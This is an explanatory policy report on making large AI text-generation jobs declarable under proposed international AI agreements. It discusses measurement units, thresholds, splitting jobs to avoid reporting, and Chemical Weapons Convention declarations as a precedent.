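# Output-Volume Reporting and Provenance Tracking for Large-Scale AI Model Generation

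## What large-scale generation is and why an agreement might require it to be declared

Output-volume reporting is a proposed rule under which companies that run AI models would have to tell an authority whenever they use a model to write more than a set amount of text for a dataset. Provenance tracking, a companion proposal, would require the dataset to carry a record of which model wrote it, when and for whom. Both address a weakness in plans to restrain AI by limiting the training of new models, which is that such limits don't cover the use of existing models to produce training data. A developer can have a powerful existing model write billions of words, then train another model on them.

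### One dataset, from prompt to student

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters, mostly by having the model predict the next token of existing text and correcting its errors. Inference means running the finished model without changing it. Somebody sends a request, called a prompt, and the model returns new tokens. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard publication on law and technology, describes both training and inference as long series of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one calculation on two numbers, such as a multiplication. Lawmakers count the FLOP used in training because the total roughly indicates how capable the model will be.

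Developers call model-written text synthetic data when they use it to train models. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains some of the teacher's abilities. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes inference at deployment, which answers customers, from inference during training, which makes training material for the next model. In the recipe Ord describes, a strong model produces large numbers of proofs and computer programs, the developer tests them, and the best go into the next model's training data. Ord also cites reports that OpenAI may have made training data for o3 from many runs of the earlier o1.

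In a hypothetical case, a company that sells maths tutoring software wants to train its own small model. It collects one million problems with known answers and sends them as prompts to a strong model, the teacher, which a cloud provider runs. The teacher attempts each problem eight times and writes out its reasoning, using 5,000 tokens per attempt, or 40 billion tokens in total. A program then checks the final answers and removes wrong solutions, near-duplicates and garbled text, which leaves a quarter of the tokens. The company trains its student, a model with 30 billion parameters, on the remaining 10 billion tokens.

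A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes two. By that rule, the student's training takes about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. If the teacher uses 500 billion parameters for every token, generating the 40 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, more than twenty times as much, without changing any parameters.

### What a limit on training leaves out

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of an agreement limiting AI training. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to stop the advance towards AI far beyond human ability. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24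 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand, hand over the code and all the training data, and wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve it on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP have no oversight. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors must be kept in a monitored facility, where its owner may keep running existing AI services.

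A training run is defined as a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters". Generating text does not do this, so the tutoring company's 40 billion tokens are ordinary permitted use, whatever the company means to do with them. Training its student model also stays under the lower threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, so training the student would take about a day and a third on the same hardware, which nobody monitors.

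A dataset six times as large would put the student over 10^22, and inspectors would then receive all the text. They would still have to work out where it came from, because the report does not have to state the data's origin. The coalition's technical staff may ask for further documents, but they would need a reason.

The draft has places where a duty to declare generation could be added. One is its list of ways to verify chip use in monitored facilities, which includes having operators declare what the chips are running and re-running the declared work. But the stated aim of that verification is to rule out prohibited activity such as large-scale training, so an operator need only answer, truthfully, "inference". Another is the definition of methods used to create frontier models, which includes data generation. Monitored training runs may use only approved methods, and the coalition could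 leave generated data off the approved list. But the definition excludes methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, such as prompting, and the restriction would cover the training run that used the data, not the job that generated it.

The regime deliberately leaves inference unrestricted. Scher and colleagues say that controls on it would have to be more invasive. Their MIRI colleague Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. Barnett adds that the regime can permit inference because today's systems are not catastrophically dangerous. This raises an objection to requiring declarations of large-scale generation. If the teacher model is harmless, a student model that imitates it should be harmless too, and the declarations would serve no purpose.

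The objection is fair, but only as long as its premise holds. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence substantially through inference alone. An agreement signed later would grandfather stronger teacher models than the ones they had in mind.

Distillation also weakens the training thresholds themselves. According to Barnett, a training limit works only if the models that can be trained below it stay harmless, and FLOP can serve as a proxy for capability only while the two rise together. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that distillation decouples what a deployed model can do from the original training run, because smaller models inherit the performance of larger ones. A student trained with 10^21 FLOP on a strong teacher's best outputs may do things that nobody would expect from 10^21 FLOP.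 It is also small enough to run outside the monitored facilities, which may not be true of the teacher.

Student models might even surpass their teachers. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go. The program played 25,000 games against itself with the help of a slow search through possible moves, trained on the results until its play without search came closer to its play with search, and then repeated the cycle. After 40 days and 29 million games, it played at professional level with the search switched off. Ord thought it not at all clear that language models could improve this way, and pointed out in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly made it work. Developers already copy capability from one model to another, so that is a better reason to require large-scale generation to be declared than this kind of self-improvement.

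### Three measures and what each would reveal

The proposals would make large generation jobs visible at different stages of a dataset's life, without restricting inference.

Providers, the companies that run the models, would make declarations at the stage when the teacher model generates text. Above some volume of tokens, the provider would tell the verifier that a job has taken place or is about to, how large it is, which model is used and for whom. With declarations from every provider, the verifier could notice that one customer had collected far more text from a strong model than any tutoring product needs. The threshold is hard to set because the synthetic datasets that developers have published differ enormously in size.

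A storage log covers the time between generating outputs and training on them. It would list where the outputs are stored, who holds them and where copies have gone. A verifier would learn from it whether a dataset has stayed with the provider or moved to a data centre with enough chips to train on it, and would know where to visit if questions arise.

Provenance records and watermarks become useful when a generated dataset is used in a training run. A provenance record is signed information that accompanies the files. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text that a detector with the key can find. Inspectors examining the training data of a monitored run could use either one to trace the text to the teacher model that generated it, then check whether the generation was declared.

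The form below is an invented example, filled in for the tutoring company's job. The last column names the party that knows each fact first-hand.

| Field | Invented entry | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Provider and site | Provider P, data centre in Oregon | Provider |
| 2. Customer | Customer C, a Swedish maker of tutoring software, acting for itself | Customer; the provider through its own checks |
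| 3. Model | Teacher T, version 4, with a fingerprint of its parameter file | Provider |
| 4. Dates | 3 to 9 March | Provider |
| 5. Volume | 40 billion tokens written, 10 billion kept | Provider for the tokens written, customer for those kept |
| 6. Purpose | Worked maths solutions, to train a student with 30 billion parameters | Customer |
| 7. Storage | One copy with the provider in Oregon, one on the customer's servers in Sweden | Provider until the download, customer afterwards |
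| 8. Marks and commitment | Provenance record attached, no watermark; fingerprint of the job's log lodged on 9 March | Provider |

Field 8 includes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that the provider submits early so that it cannot change the log later without detection. The form contains none of the generated text.

The last column shows the weaknesses. A provider can vouch for the model, the dates and the number of tokens generated, because it already records these for billing. It has only the customer's word for the purpose, since forty billion tokens of worked algebra look much the same whether the customer plans to train a student model on them or publish them as an answer book. It also has only the customer's word for how much of the output survives filtering and what copies are made after the download. A job on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download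 and run, may have no provider to fill in the form.

### How far the ideas have got

Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly treated inference as a harmless use of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three goals: locating AI chips, ruling out large training runs on known chips, and checking that tests of a model are authentic. In MIRI's plain-language *Summary*, the claim to be verified is a state's assurance that "I'm only using these chips for inference", and the verifier's work ends once that claim is confirmed. One technique that Scher and Thiergart favour would permit generation jobs by design. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but limit their connection to everything else, leaving enough capacity to send out tokens but too little to take part in a large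 training run. Scher and Thiergart do say that international rules may later have to cover inference, and that monitoring it would be difficult.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider deployment as well as development. One of their goals is to verify that models and their outputs "were generated as claimed", which is close to what a verifier would want from the form above. However, they focus on uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. The tutoring company's 40 billion tokens would take far less, about 470 H100s for one day at the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

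Current law also sets its thresholds by training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the threshold regimes of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that none imposes obligations on inference. The EU presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The US reporting rule, since revoked, started at 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold and, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), counts compute from later fine-tuning. The revoked US order also required cloud companies to report very large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes this as evidence that reporting by providers is workable, though nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if people tried to cheat.

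Two Californian laws address generated data indirectly. According to Mintz's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* (2026), AB 2013 requires developers to publish the approximate volume of their training datasets and whether these contain synthetic information. This duty falls on the developer training the student model, so the teacher model's provider has nothing to disclose under it. The state's AI Transparency Act requires provenance disclosures, but TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* reports that it applies to services with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, not text. No known statute or treaty sets requirements based on the number of tokens a model generates.

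The closest existing equivalent to a declaration requirement is a rule for counting training compute. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an annex on what counts as training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, this includes synthetic data generation. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that, for distilled models, the original model's compute also counts.

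If the draft agreement adopted the European way of counting, the compute used to generate the teacher's output would be added to the student's training, bringing the tutoring company's total to about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, well over the monitoring threshold. Adding the teacher's own training as well would push the student of any model trained above 10^24 FLOP into the banned range, and Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. These calculations depend on the company disclosing where its data came from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the existing regimes has an independent technical means of detecting that a developer has used distillation to stay under a threshold. To check the tutoring company's total, a verifier would need a separate record of the 40 billion tokens, which the provider has.

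## Choosing the unit and the reporting threshold

A provider could record those 40 billion tokens as text, calculations, machine time, storage, money or requests. A reporting rule needs one of these units before it can set a threshold. The table gives the size of the tutoring company's job in seven units. It assumes that H100 chips run at half their peak speed, that a token of English is about four characters long, and that the provider charges an invented price of $5 per million tokens.

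| Unit | Size of the tutoring company's job | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens delivered | 40 billion, or 4 billion if the provider hides the reasoning | Provider and customer |
| Tokens generated, with hidden reasoning | 40 billion | Provider |
| FLOP | 4 × 10^22 | Nobody directly; the provider can calculate it |
| Chip-hours | About 11,000 on H100s | Data centre operator |
| Bytes stored | About 160 gigabytes of plain text | Whoever holds the files |
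| Money | $200,000 | The accountants on both sides |
| Requests | 8 million, or 1 million if each asks for eight attempts | Provider |

### What each unit measures

Tokens are the natural starting point because providers already count them for billing. But each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and two tokenizers can cut the same page into different numbers of tokens, especially if the page contains computer code or a language other than English. A provider whose tokenizer packs more characters into each token would report fewer tokens for the same text. The verifier could correct for this by publishing a reference tokenizer and asking providers to recount a sample of their output with it.

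Counting only the tokens in the customer's download leaves out hidden reasoning. Many recent models generate long reasoning before they answer, and some providers send the customer only the answer. If the tutoring company's provider did this and each finished solution ran to 500 tokens, the company would receive 4 billion of the 40 billion tokens. For an outside customer, 4 billion is a fair measure of the dataset, since the customer can't train a student model on reasoning it never receives. But the provider can keep all 40 billion and may want them for its own next model, so a declaration should include everything the model generated and list the delivered amount separately.

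Even a full count of generated tokens misses one way of copying a model. In logit distillation, the teacher processes existing text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The student trains to match these probabilities. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a model for use on people's own devices, describes a pre-training phase in which the model acquired its broad knowledge and reasoning this way. The teacher need not generate any tokens. A teacher that uses 100 billion parameters and processes a trillion tokens would perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and its provider could truthfully declare an output of zero. To close this gap, the rule would have to count every position at which a student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

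Reporting generation in FLOP would put it on the same scale as the limits on training, but someone has to calculate the figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study that outside researchers wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes two methods. One multiplies parameters by tokens. The other multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which matters little when thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

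The first method requires knowing how many parameters a model uses for each token, which outsiders often don't. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives 355 billion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. Only the active parameters count towards FLOP, so a provider could understate a job by understating how many its model uses. It could also try to exploit number formats, because chips perform roughly twice as many operations per second when each number is half as long. To address this, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement counts either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

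Chip-hours are the unit data centre operators know best. Cloud customers already have to state how many machines they want, of what type and for how long (Seferis and Fist 2026, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*). The verifier would have to convert hours on different chips to a common standard, such as the H100. Even then, chip-hours measure how long somebody occupied the machines, not how much text the machines produced. Erben and colleagues say that chips reach 20 to 60% of their peak speed in training, and that operators cannot measure this share separately for two programs on one chip. A provider that serves chat customers and generates a dataset on the same machines could attribute most of the hours to chat.

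Bytes measure the size of the stored dataset rather than the work done to generate it. A byte count would help an inspector who finds an undeclared disk, but ordinary compression shrinks text to a fraction of its size, and deleted files leave nothing to measure. Stored probabilities inflate the count, because a full set for one token can take up hundreds of kilobytes.

Requests are the easiest unit to manipulate. The tutoring company could generate as much text with far fewer requests by asking for eight attempts in each request or putting ten problems into each prompt.

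Money has the advantage that companies already record it and auditors already check it. Erben and colleagues considered it as a replacement for FLOP in training thresholds, where 10^25 FLOP would correspond to about $7 million. They found that the threshold would need frequent adjustment, because the price of a given amount of computing falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year, and that nobody has settled which costs belong in the total. Money is also harder to use for generation, because a provider that generates a dataset for its own use doesn't bill anyone.

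Generated tokens are the best main unit, because the provider already counts them and they are close to what a student model learns from. The other units are more useful as checks. If the tutoring company's provider declared 4 billion tokens but the data centre's records showed 11,000 chip-hours, the verifier would have good reason to ask what the chips were doing.

### Samples that nobody keeps

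The tutoring company keeps only the attempts that pass a test, a method developers call rejection sampling. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on GLM-4.5's successor, describes using this method on logic problems with checkable answers. The GLM-4.5 team threw out repetitive, very short and unfinished answers, checked those that had a known solution, and used other models to score the rest. It also dropped the half of its prompts that had drawn the shortest responses, and results in maths and science improved by 2 to 4% with half as much training data. Generating four responses to each of the remaining prompts added another 1 to 2%.

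A smaller dataset can therefore be better, and its size is a poor guide to how much output the developer generated to make it. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer might keep the best of ten answers or the best of a hundred, so no fixed number of FLOP corresponds to one finished example. If the developer kept one answer in a hundred, a dataset of 5 billion tokens would be left from 500 billion generated tokens.

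If a rule counted only the tokens kept, developers could stay below the threshold by selecting more strictly, which would also improve their data. The verifier would also have to rely on the customer's count, whereas the provider's meter records every attempt. Counting all generated tokens overstates the size of some jobs. A company whose teacher model fails nine times in ten would report a large job but end up with a small dataset. That error is tolerable because the rule only requires a report.

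### How large real datasets are

Some of the largest published jobs rewrite existing text. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of 6.3 trillion tokens that a team at Nvidia built from web pages. A model with 12 billion parameters rewrote poor pages in the style of Wikipedia and turned good ones into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers. It wrote almost 1.9 trillion tokens. A year later, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reported that applying five such prompts to pages of the next quality grade produced 2.1 trillion more.

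Worked reasoning comes in smaller amounts. The GLM-4.5 team collected questions and answers from web pages and books, then had a reasoning model write out the steps between them. The diagram of training stages in *GLM-4.5* lists this material as 500 billion of about 23 trillion training tokens. That figure counts only tokens used in training, so the reasoning model may have written many more.

Datasets for the last stages of training can be much smaller. Erben and colleagues use a figure of about 150 million tokens for the better and worse answers with which the Allen Institute for AI refined its 405-billion-parameter model Tülu. Nvidia's 2.1 trillion tokens are 14,000 times as many.

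Ranking these jobs by volume would put Nvidia's rewriting first, though it is probably the least worrying. Su and colleagues explain that a small model was good enough because it only changed the style of text they supplied and was not used as a store of knowledge. Reasoning data, by contrast, carries over some of the teacher's skill.

Rewriting also involves a lot of reading, which a count of written tokens leaves out. The model read the good pages five times, once for each kind of rewriting, and read about 2.7 trillion tokens in total. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, it used about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP to write and 6.4 × 10^22 to read. Leaving out reading hardly matters for a job like the tutoring company's, where the model writes long answers to short questions.

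### What different thresholds would cover

The same rule of thumb converts any token threshold into FLOP. If a teacher with 100 billion active parameters writes 500 billion tokens, as many as in the GLM-4.5 reasoning data, the calculation is:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (500 × 10^9) = 10^23 FLOP

Generating five billion tokens with the same teacher takes 10^21 FLOP. The draft agreement's monitoring threshold for training is 10^22 FLOP, which corresponds to 50 billion tokens. The table shows which of five jobs a provider would have to declare at each threshold, counting only the FLOP used to generate the output.

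| Job | Tokens generated | Active parameters | FLOP | At 5 billion tokens | At 50 billion tokens | At 500 billion tokens | At 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting web pages (Su and colleagues) | 1.9 trillion | 12 billion | 4.5 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning data on the scale of GLM-4.5, assumed teacher | 500 billion | 100 billion | 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
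| Bulk translation by a small model, invented | 500 billion | 1 billion | 10^21 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tutoring company, invented | 40 billion | 500 billion | 4 × 10^22 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Small reasoning set, invented | 5 billion | 100 billion | 10^21 | Yes | No | No | No |

A threshold of 500 billion tokens would produce few declarations, and most of them would add little to what inspectors could learn anyway. A student model the size of the tutoring company's crosses the monitoring line after training on about 56 billion tokens, and inspectors can then see all its training data. Declarations would be most useful for smaller datasets, because nobody inspects the training that uses them.

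A reporting threshold of 5 billion tokens would cover ordinary commercial services. A chat service with a million daily users who each receive 5,000 tokens generates that much every day. The rule could exempt text that nobody keeps as a dataset, but the provider would then have to rely on what the customer says it will do with the text.

Some valuable datasets would fall below even this threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a set of school maths problems after further training on synthetic data, using about 2% of the computation of its original training. They add that models this small seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, so the gain may not extend beyond maths.

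Hardware also sets a practical lower limit on the threshold. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week of training. If they generated text as efficiently as they train, which is unlikely, they could produce 5 billion tokens with the 100-billion-parameter teacher in less than a day. A verifier would have little chance of noticing that job if nobody declared it.

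Varying the threshold with the teacher model would make more sense, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by setting different declaration thresholds for different classes of chemicals. Providers might declare jobs above 5 billion tokens for the most capable models and only much larger jobs for models like Nvidia's rewriter. Active parameter count is a poor guide to a model's ability, so the verifier would have to keep a list of models and decide which threshold applies to each.

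Negotiators could not simply take the numbers from existing proposals, which disagree widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals whose compute thresholds for training run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. For the 100-billion-parameter teacher, that range corresponds to 5 billion to 50 trillion tokens. Any initial threshold would also need revising as models improve. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the EU's training threshold twice a year. The draft agreement allows the head of its technical body to change the FLOP thresholds at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it.

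### Whether generation counts towards the student's training

Another dispute is whether the FLOP spent generating data should count toward the student's training total. Erben and colleagues would exclude them if the data is reusable. Their rule counts only computing that directly updates the finished model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Generating text that could train any model meets neither condition.

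AlphaGo Zero's games against itself do meet the second, because they reflected the program's own play at that moment and would be much less useful for training a different program. The search behind each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on the move took 10^11. A total that left out the compute used to generate the games would be a small fraction of the real figure.

Erben and colleagues also have practical reasons. An auditor would find it hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. Discarded samples make the FLOP per example impossible to standardise. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, contains output from 17 models, many from companies that don't disclose their compute. Erben and colleagues also don't want the rules to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

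In distillation, they count the teacher's computing when the teacher supplies probabilities, as in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, but not when it supplies finished text. A developer could therefore keep its total low by distilling from the teacher's text.

European law seems to do the opposite. Like the Commission's guidelines, the AI Act itself lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards training compute, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Counting this compute can bring a student model under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission generally applies these rules to models that generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. A student with 30 billion parameters that trains once on 500 billion tokens uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the threshold. If the 10^23 FLOP used to generate those tokens also count, the total is 1.9 × 10^23. The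 guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

Another approach is to report the computing used to run models directly. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for standard measurement and reporting of the computing used to train and run AI models, with hard caps on both. Whoever ran the teacher would then record the generation job, and nobody would have to decide how much of it belongs to a particular student.

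A declaration has the same advantage. Most of the practical objections from Erben and colleagues are about how hard it is to trace a student's data back to the computing behind it, which the teacher's provider doesn't need to do. If regulators left reusable data out of the student's total, the declaration would be the only official record of the 4 × 10^22 FLOP behind the tutoring company's model.

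### Splitting a job to stay below the threshold

A customer that wants to avoid a declaration can split a large job into small ones. Banks call this structuring when people break up a large payment to avoid a reporting requirement. Seferis and Fist describe how AI developers could similarly conceal training by running it in successive parts under different accounts, spreading it over several providers at once, or disguising it as other work. They conclude that cloud companies could probably detect these tactics.

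Generation would be harder to police than training. Splitting a training run requires passing the partly trained model from one account to the next or keeping the parts synchronised, and a provider can see the data transfers involved in either. Prompts don't depend on one another, so the tutoring company could divide its million problems among ten accounts that never exchange data and combine the answers on its own computers. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a leading model, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips.

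The usual answer to structuring is to add up a customer's activity over time. A provider would total everything one customer generated in, say, the past twelve months, across all of that customer's accounts and projects. The total should also cover all the provider's models, since a dataset like UltraFeedback contains outputs from many.

The same threshold is much stricter over a year than over a month. A customer that stayed just below 50 billion tokens per month could collect 500 billion in under a year without a declaration. If the threshold were 50 billion per year, that would take more than ten years. Seferis and Fist argue similarly about training. They consider a system effective if it delays an evader by at least three years, because the leading models will have advanced by then. The period should also be rolling, because otherwise a customer could generate 49 billion tokens in the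 last week of December and another 49 billion in the first week of January without a declaration.

One provider's totals don't show what a customer generates elsewhere. Seferis and Fist suggest that cloud companies share information about large workloads with each other or with a central body, using customer codes in place of names. To add up the parts of a split job, the central body would need reports of amounts below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 billion tokens and providers confidentially report every customer above 5 billion. Anyone who exceeds the threshold using ten or fewer providers would then appear in at least one report. This would also produce many reports about customers who have done nothing unusual.

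Resellers would distort the totals as well. A company that offers a teacher model through its own app would appear as one very large customer, and the provider could not tell whether it serves a million people or one. The provider would also need to know which accounts belong together, because ten shell companies with the same owner would otherwise look like ten customers.

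## Chemical Weapons Convention production declarations as a model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, offers a precedent for a declaration rule on generated text. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of the substances used to make them are also used in pesticides, plastics and inks. It therefore lets companies keep making these substances but requires them to report what they make. Large-scale text generation is similar in that it is legal and usually harmless but can contribute to something that an agreement forbids.

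Companies report to an authority in their own country. In Britain, this authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The state then sends its figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and has 193 member states. The report on each year's activity is due within 90 days of the year's end.

### Three lists and everything else

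The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by danger and commercial use. Schedule 1 contains weapons agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and weapon ingredients with limited commercial use. Schedule 3 contains toxic chemicals and weapon ingredients that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use to make plastics. A fourth class covers plants that make other organic chemicals in bulk.

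The inspection rules in the table come from the UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and the declaration thresholds come from the treaty. The visit counts come from the OPCW's annual report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025).

| Class | Yearly amount that a site must declare | Yearly amount that allows inspection | Notice | Longest visit | Inspectable sites visited in 2024 |
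|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, apart from up to 100 grams in a research laboratory | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit | 11 of 28 |
| Schedule 2 | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | 42 of 229 |
| Schedule 3 | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 of 374 |
| Other organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 137 of 4,441 |

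The Chemical Weapons Convention sets lower declaration thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. A plant must declare more than a kilogram of the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemical, but it can make up to 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical without declaring it. The inspection threshold for Schedule 2 is ten times the declaration threshold, so the OPCW may inspect only half of the 457 Schedule 2 sites it knows of. A Schedule 2 site can be inspected if it exceeded the inspection threshold in any of the past three years.

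The fourth class makes up 84% of the sites that states declare, and it is the one most like AI generation, because its companies make no chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules. According to the UK government's guide, these companies matter because their equipment is versatile enough to make toxic chemicals too. The rules for this class, in Part IX of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), cover unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, which are individual carbon compounds that a chemist can identify and name.

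A site must declare itself if it made more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals in total during the previous year, or if any plant on the site made more than 30 tonnes of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons, such as oil refineries, are exempt.

The declaration is short. It gives the site's name, owner, address, main activities and approximate number of plants. The site reports its total production as under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or above 10,000 tonnes. For phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine chemicals, the lowest range ends at 200 tonnes, the point at which inspection becomes possible. The site doesn't have to disclose its customers or recipes. According to the UK government's guide, inspectors arrive with little or no knowledge of what the plant does.

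### What inspectors do

Software picks sites in the fourth class for inspection at random, with weights that take account of geographical spread, what the OPCW already knows about each site, and proposals from member states. No site receives more than two of these inspections a year. Each state also has a yearly cap on inspections of Schedule 3 and fourth-class sites combined, which is three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 declared sites can receive eight inspections a year, and a state with 340 or more can receive 20.

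For the fourth class, the state gets at least 120 hours' notice. Two to four inspectors usually arrive with government escorts, and the company spends up to three hours explaining the site. The inspectors then walk through the plant and, if the state agrees that it would help, compare the plant's records with the declaration. They have 24 hours unless the state allows more. Their main task is to confirm that the site makes no Schedule 1 chemical, and they may take samples to do so.

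Inspectors rarely take samples at industry sites. According to OPCW figures, six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved sampling, compared with 11 of 241 in 2015. Inspectors recorded no doubts about compliance in 2024, but 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention. After 108 inspections, they recommended that the declaration include more information. Three more sites turned out not to qualify for inspection because of mistakes in their declarations. The inspections work well as an audit of paperwork, but they reveal much less about secret production because inspectors visit only declared sites.

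At the 2024 rate, a site in the fourth class would receive a visit about once every 32 years. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic. In a statement to other member states, India (2025) noted that only 210 were planned for 2026 and urged a return to 241 in 2027. A lack of money may prevent this. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and that its head had told staff operations would pause in December. An AI agreement led by the United States and China would depend even more on the states it had to inspect.

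### How often the declarations match

The OPCW can check declarations without on-site inspections by comparing trading partners' reports. Each state reports how much of every Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it exported to and imported from each country, so every shipment should appear in two states' figures. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), the OPCW counts a mismatch when one state declares a transfer above the declaration threshold and the other declares nothing, or when both declare it and their figures differ by more than the threshold.

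In the declarations for 2019, 581 of the 817 transfers above the threshold did not match, involving 92 states. For 2023, the OPCW counted 567 mismatches among 807 transfers, involving 89 states. The mismatch rate was 71% for 2019 and still 70% for 2023, more than 25 years after the treaty took effect.

Neither organisation divides the mismatches by cause, but the OPCW's own figures show that some arise because one trading partner declared nothing. Its annual report counts 124 states that took part in Schedule 3 trade in 2023. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that only 88 states had declared any activity of their own for that year by the end of 2024. At least 36 states therefore appear in the trade figures only because a partner named them. Some may have bought too little to be required to report, but others probably should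 have reported and didn't. Of the 88 states that declared, 20 did so late, half of them by more than a month.

Ordinary trade could produce many more mismatches between the importing and exporting states' declarations. A cargo may leave port in December and arrive in January, or pass through a third country that only one state mentions. One state may count a chemical sold in a mixture when the other does not. An importer may never have heard of the Convention. Together, these innocent mismatches make comparing declarations nearly useless for finding a weapon, because a real diversion would look like another clerical mistake.

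Schedule 1 transfers show that matching can work. States must notify the OPCW of each transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical in advance and declare it afterwards. Both sides notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers in the declarations for 2023. Specialists handle these few tiny shipments, so matching would probably work less well in a busier trade. But Schedule 1 reporting also has the advantage that both sides report the same identifiable transfer, while Schedule 2 and 3 figures are national yearly totals, from which nobody can tell which shipment caused a discrepancy.

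### Secrecy, and an inspection nobody has requested

The OPCW classifies confidential information at three levels, and a commission of member states settles disputes over breaches. Eight states have declared that they possessed chemical weapons, but the annual report names only seven because the eighth asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected. For 2023, 41 states sent their declarations through a secure electronic system.

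The rules for the fourth class are looser. Any member state can request and receive the list of sites, including addresses, owners and production ranges. Confidentiality for this class depends mainly on the form containing little information.

During on-site inspections, companies protect confidential information through managed access, which lets the inspected state control what the team sees. The treaty allows a company to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. The company can also limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. The inspectors lock and seal the room where they keep the company's information.

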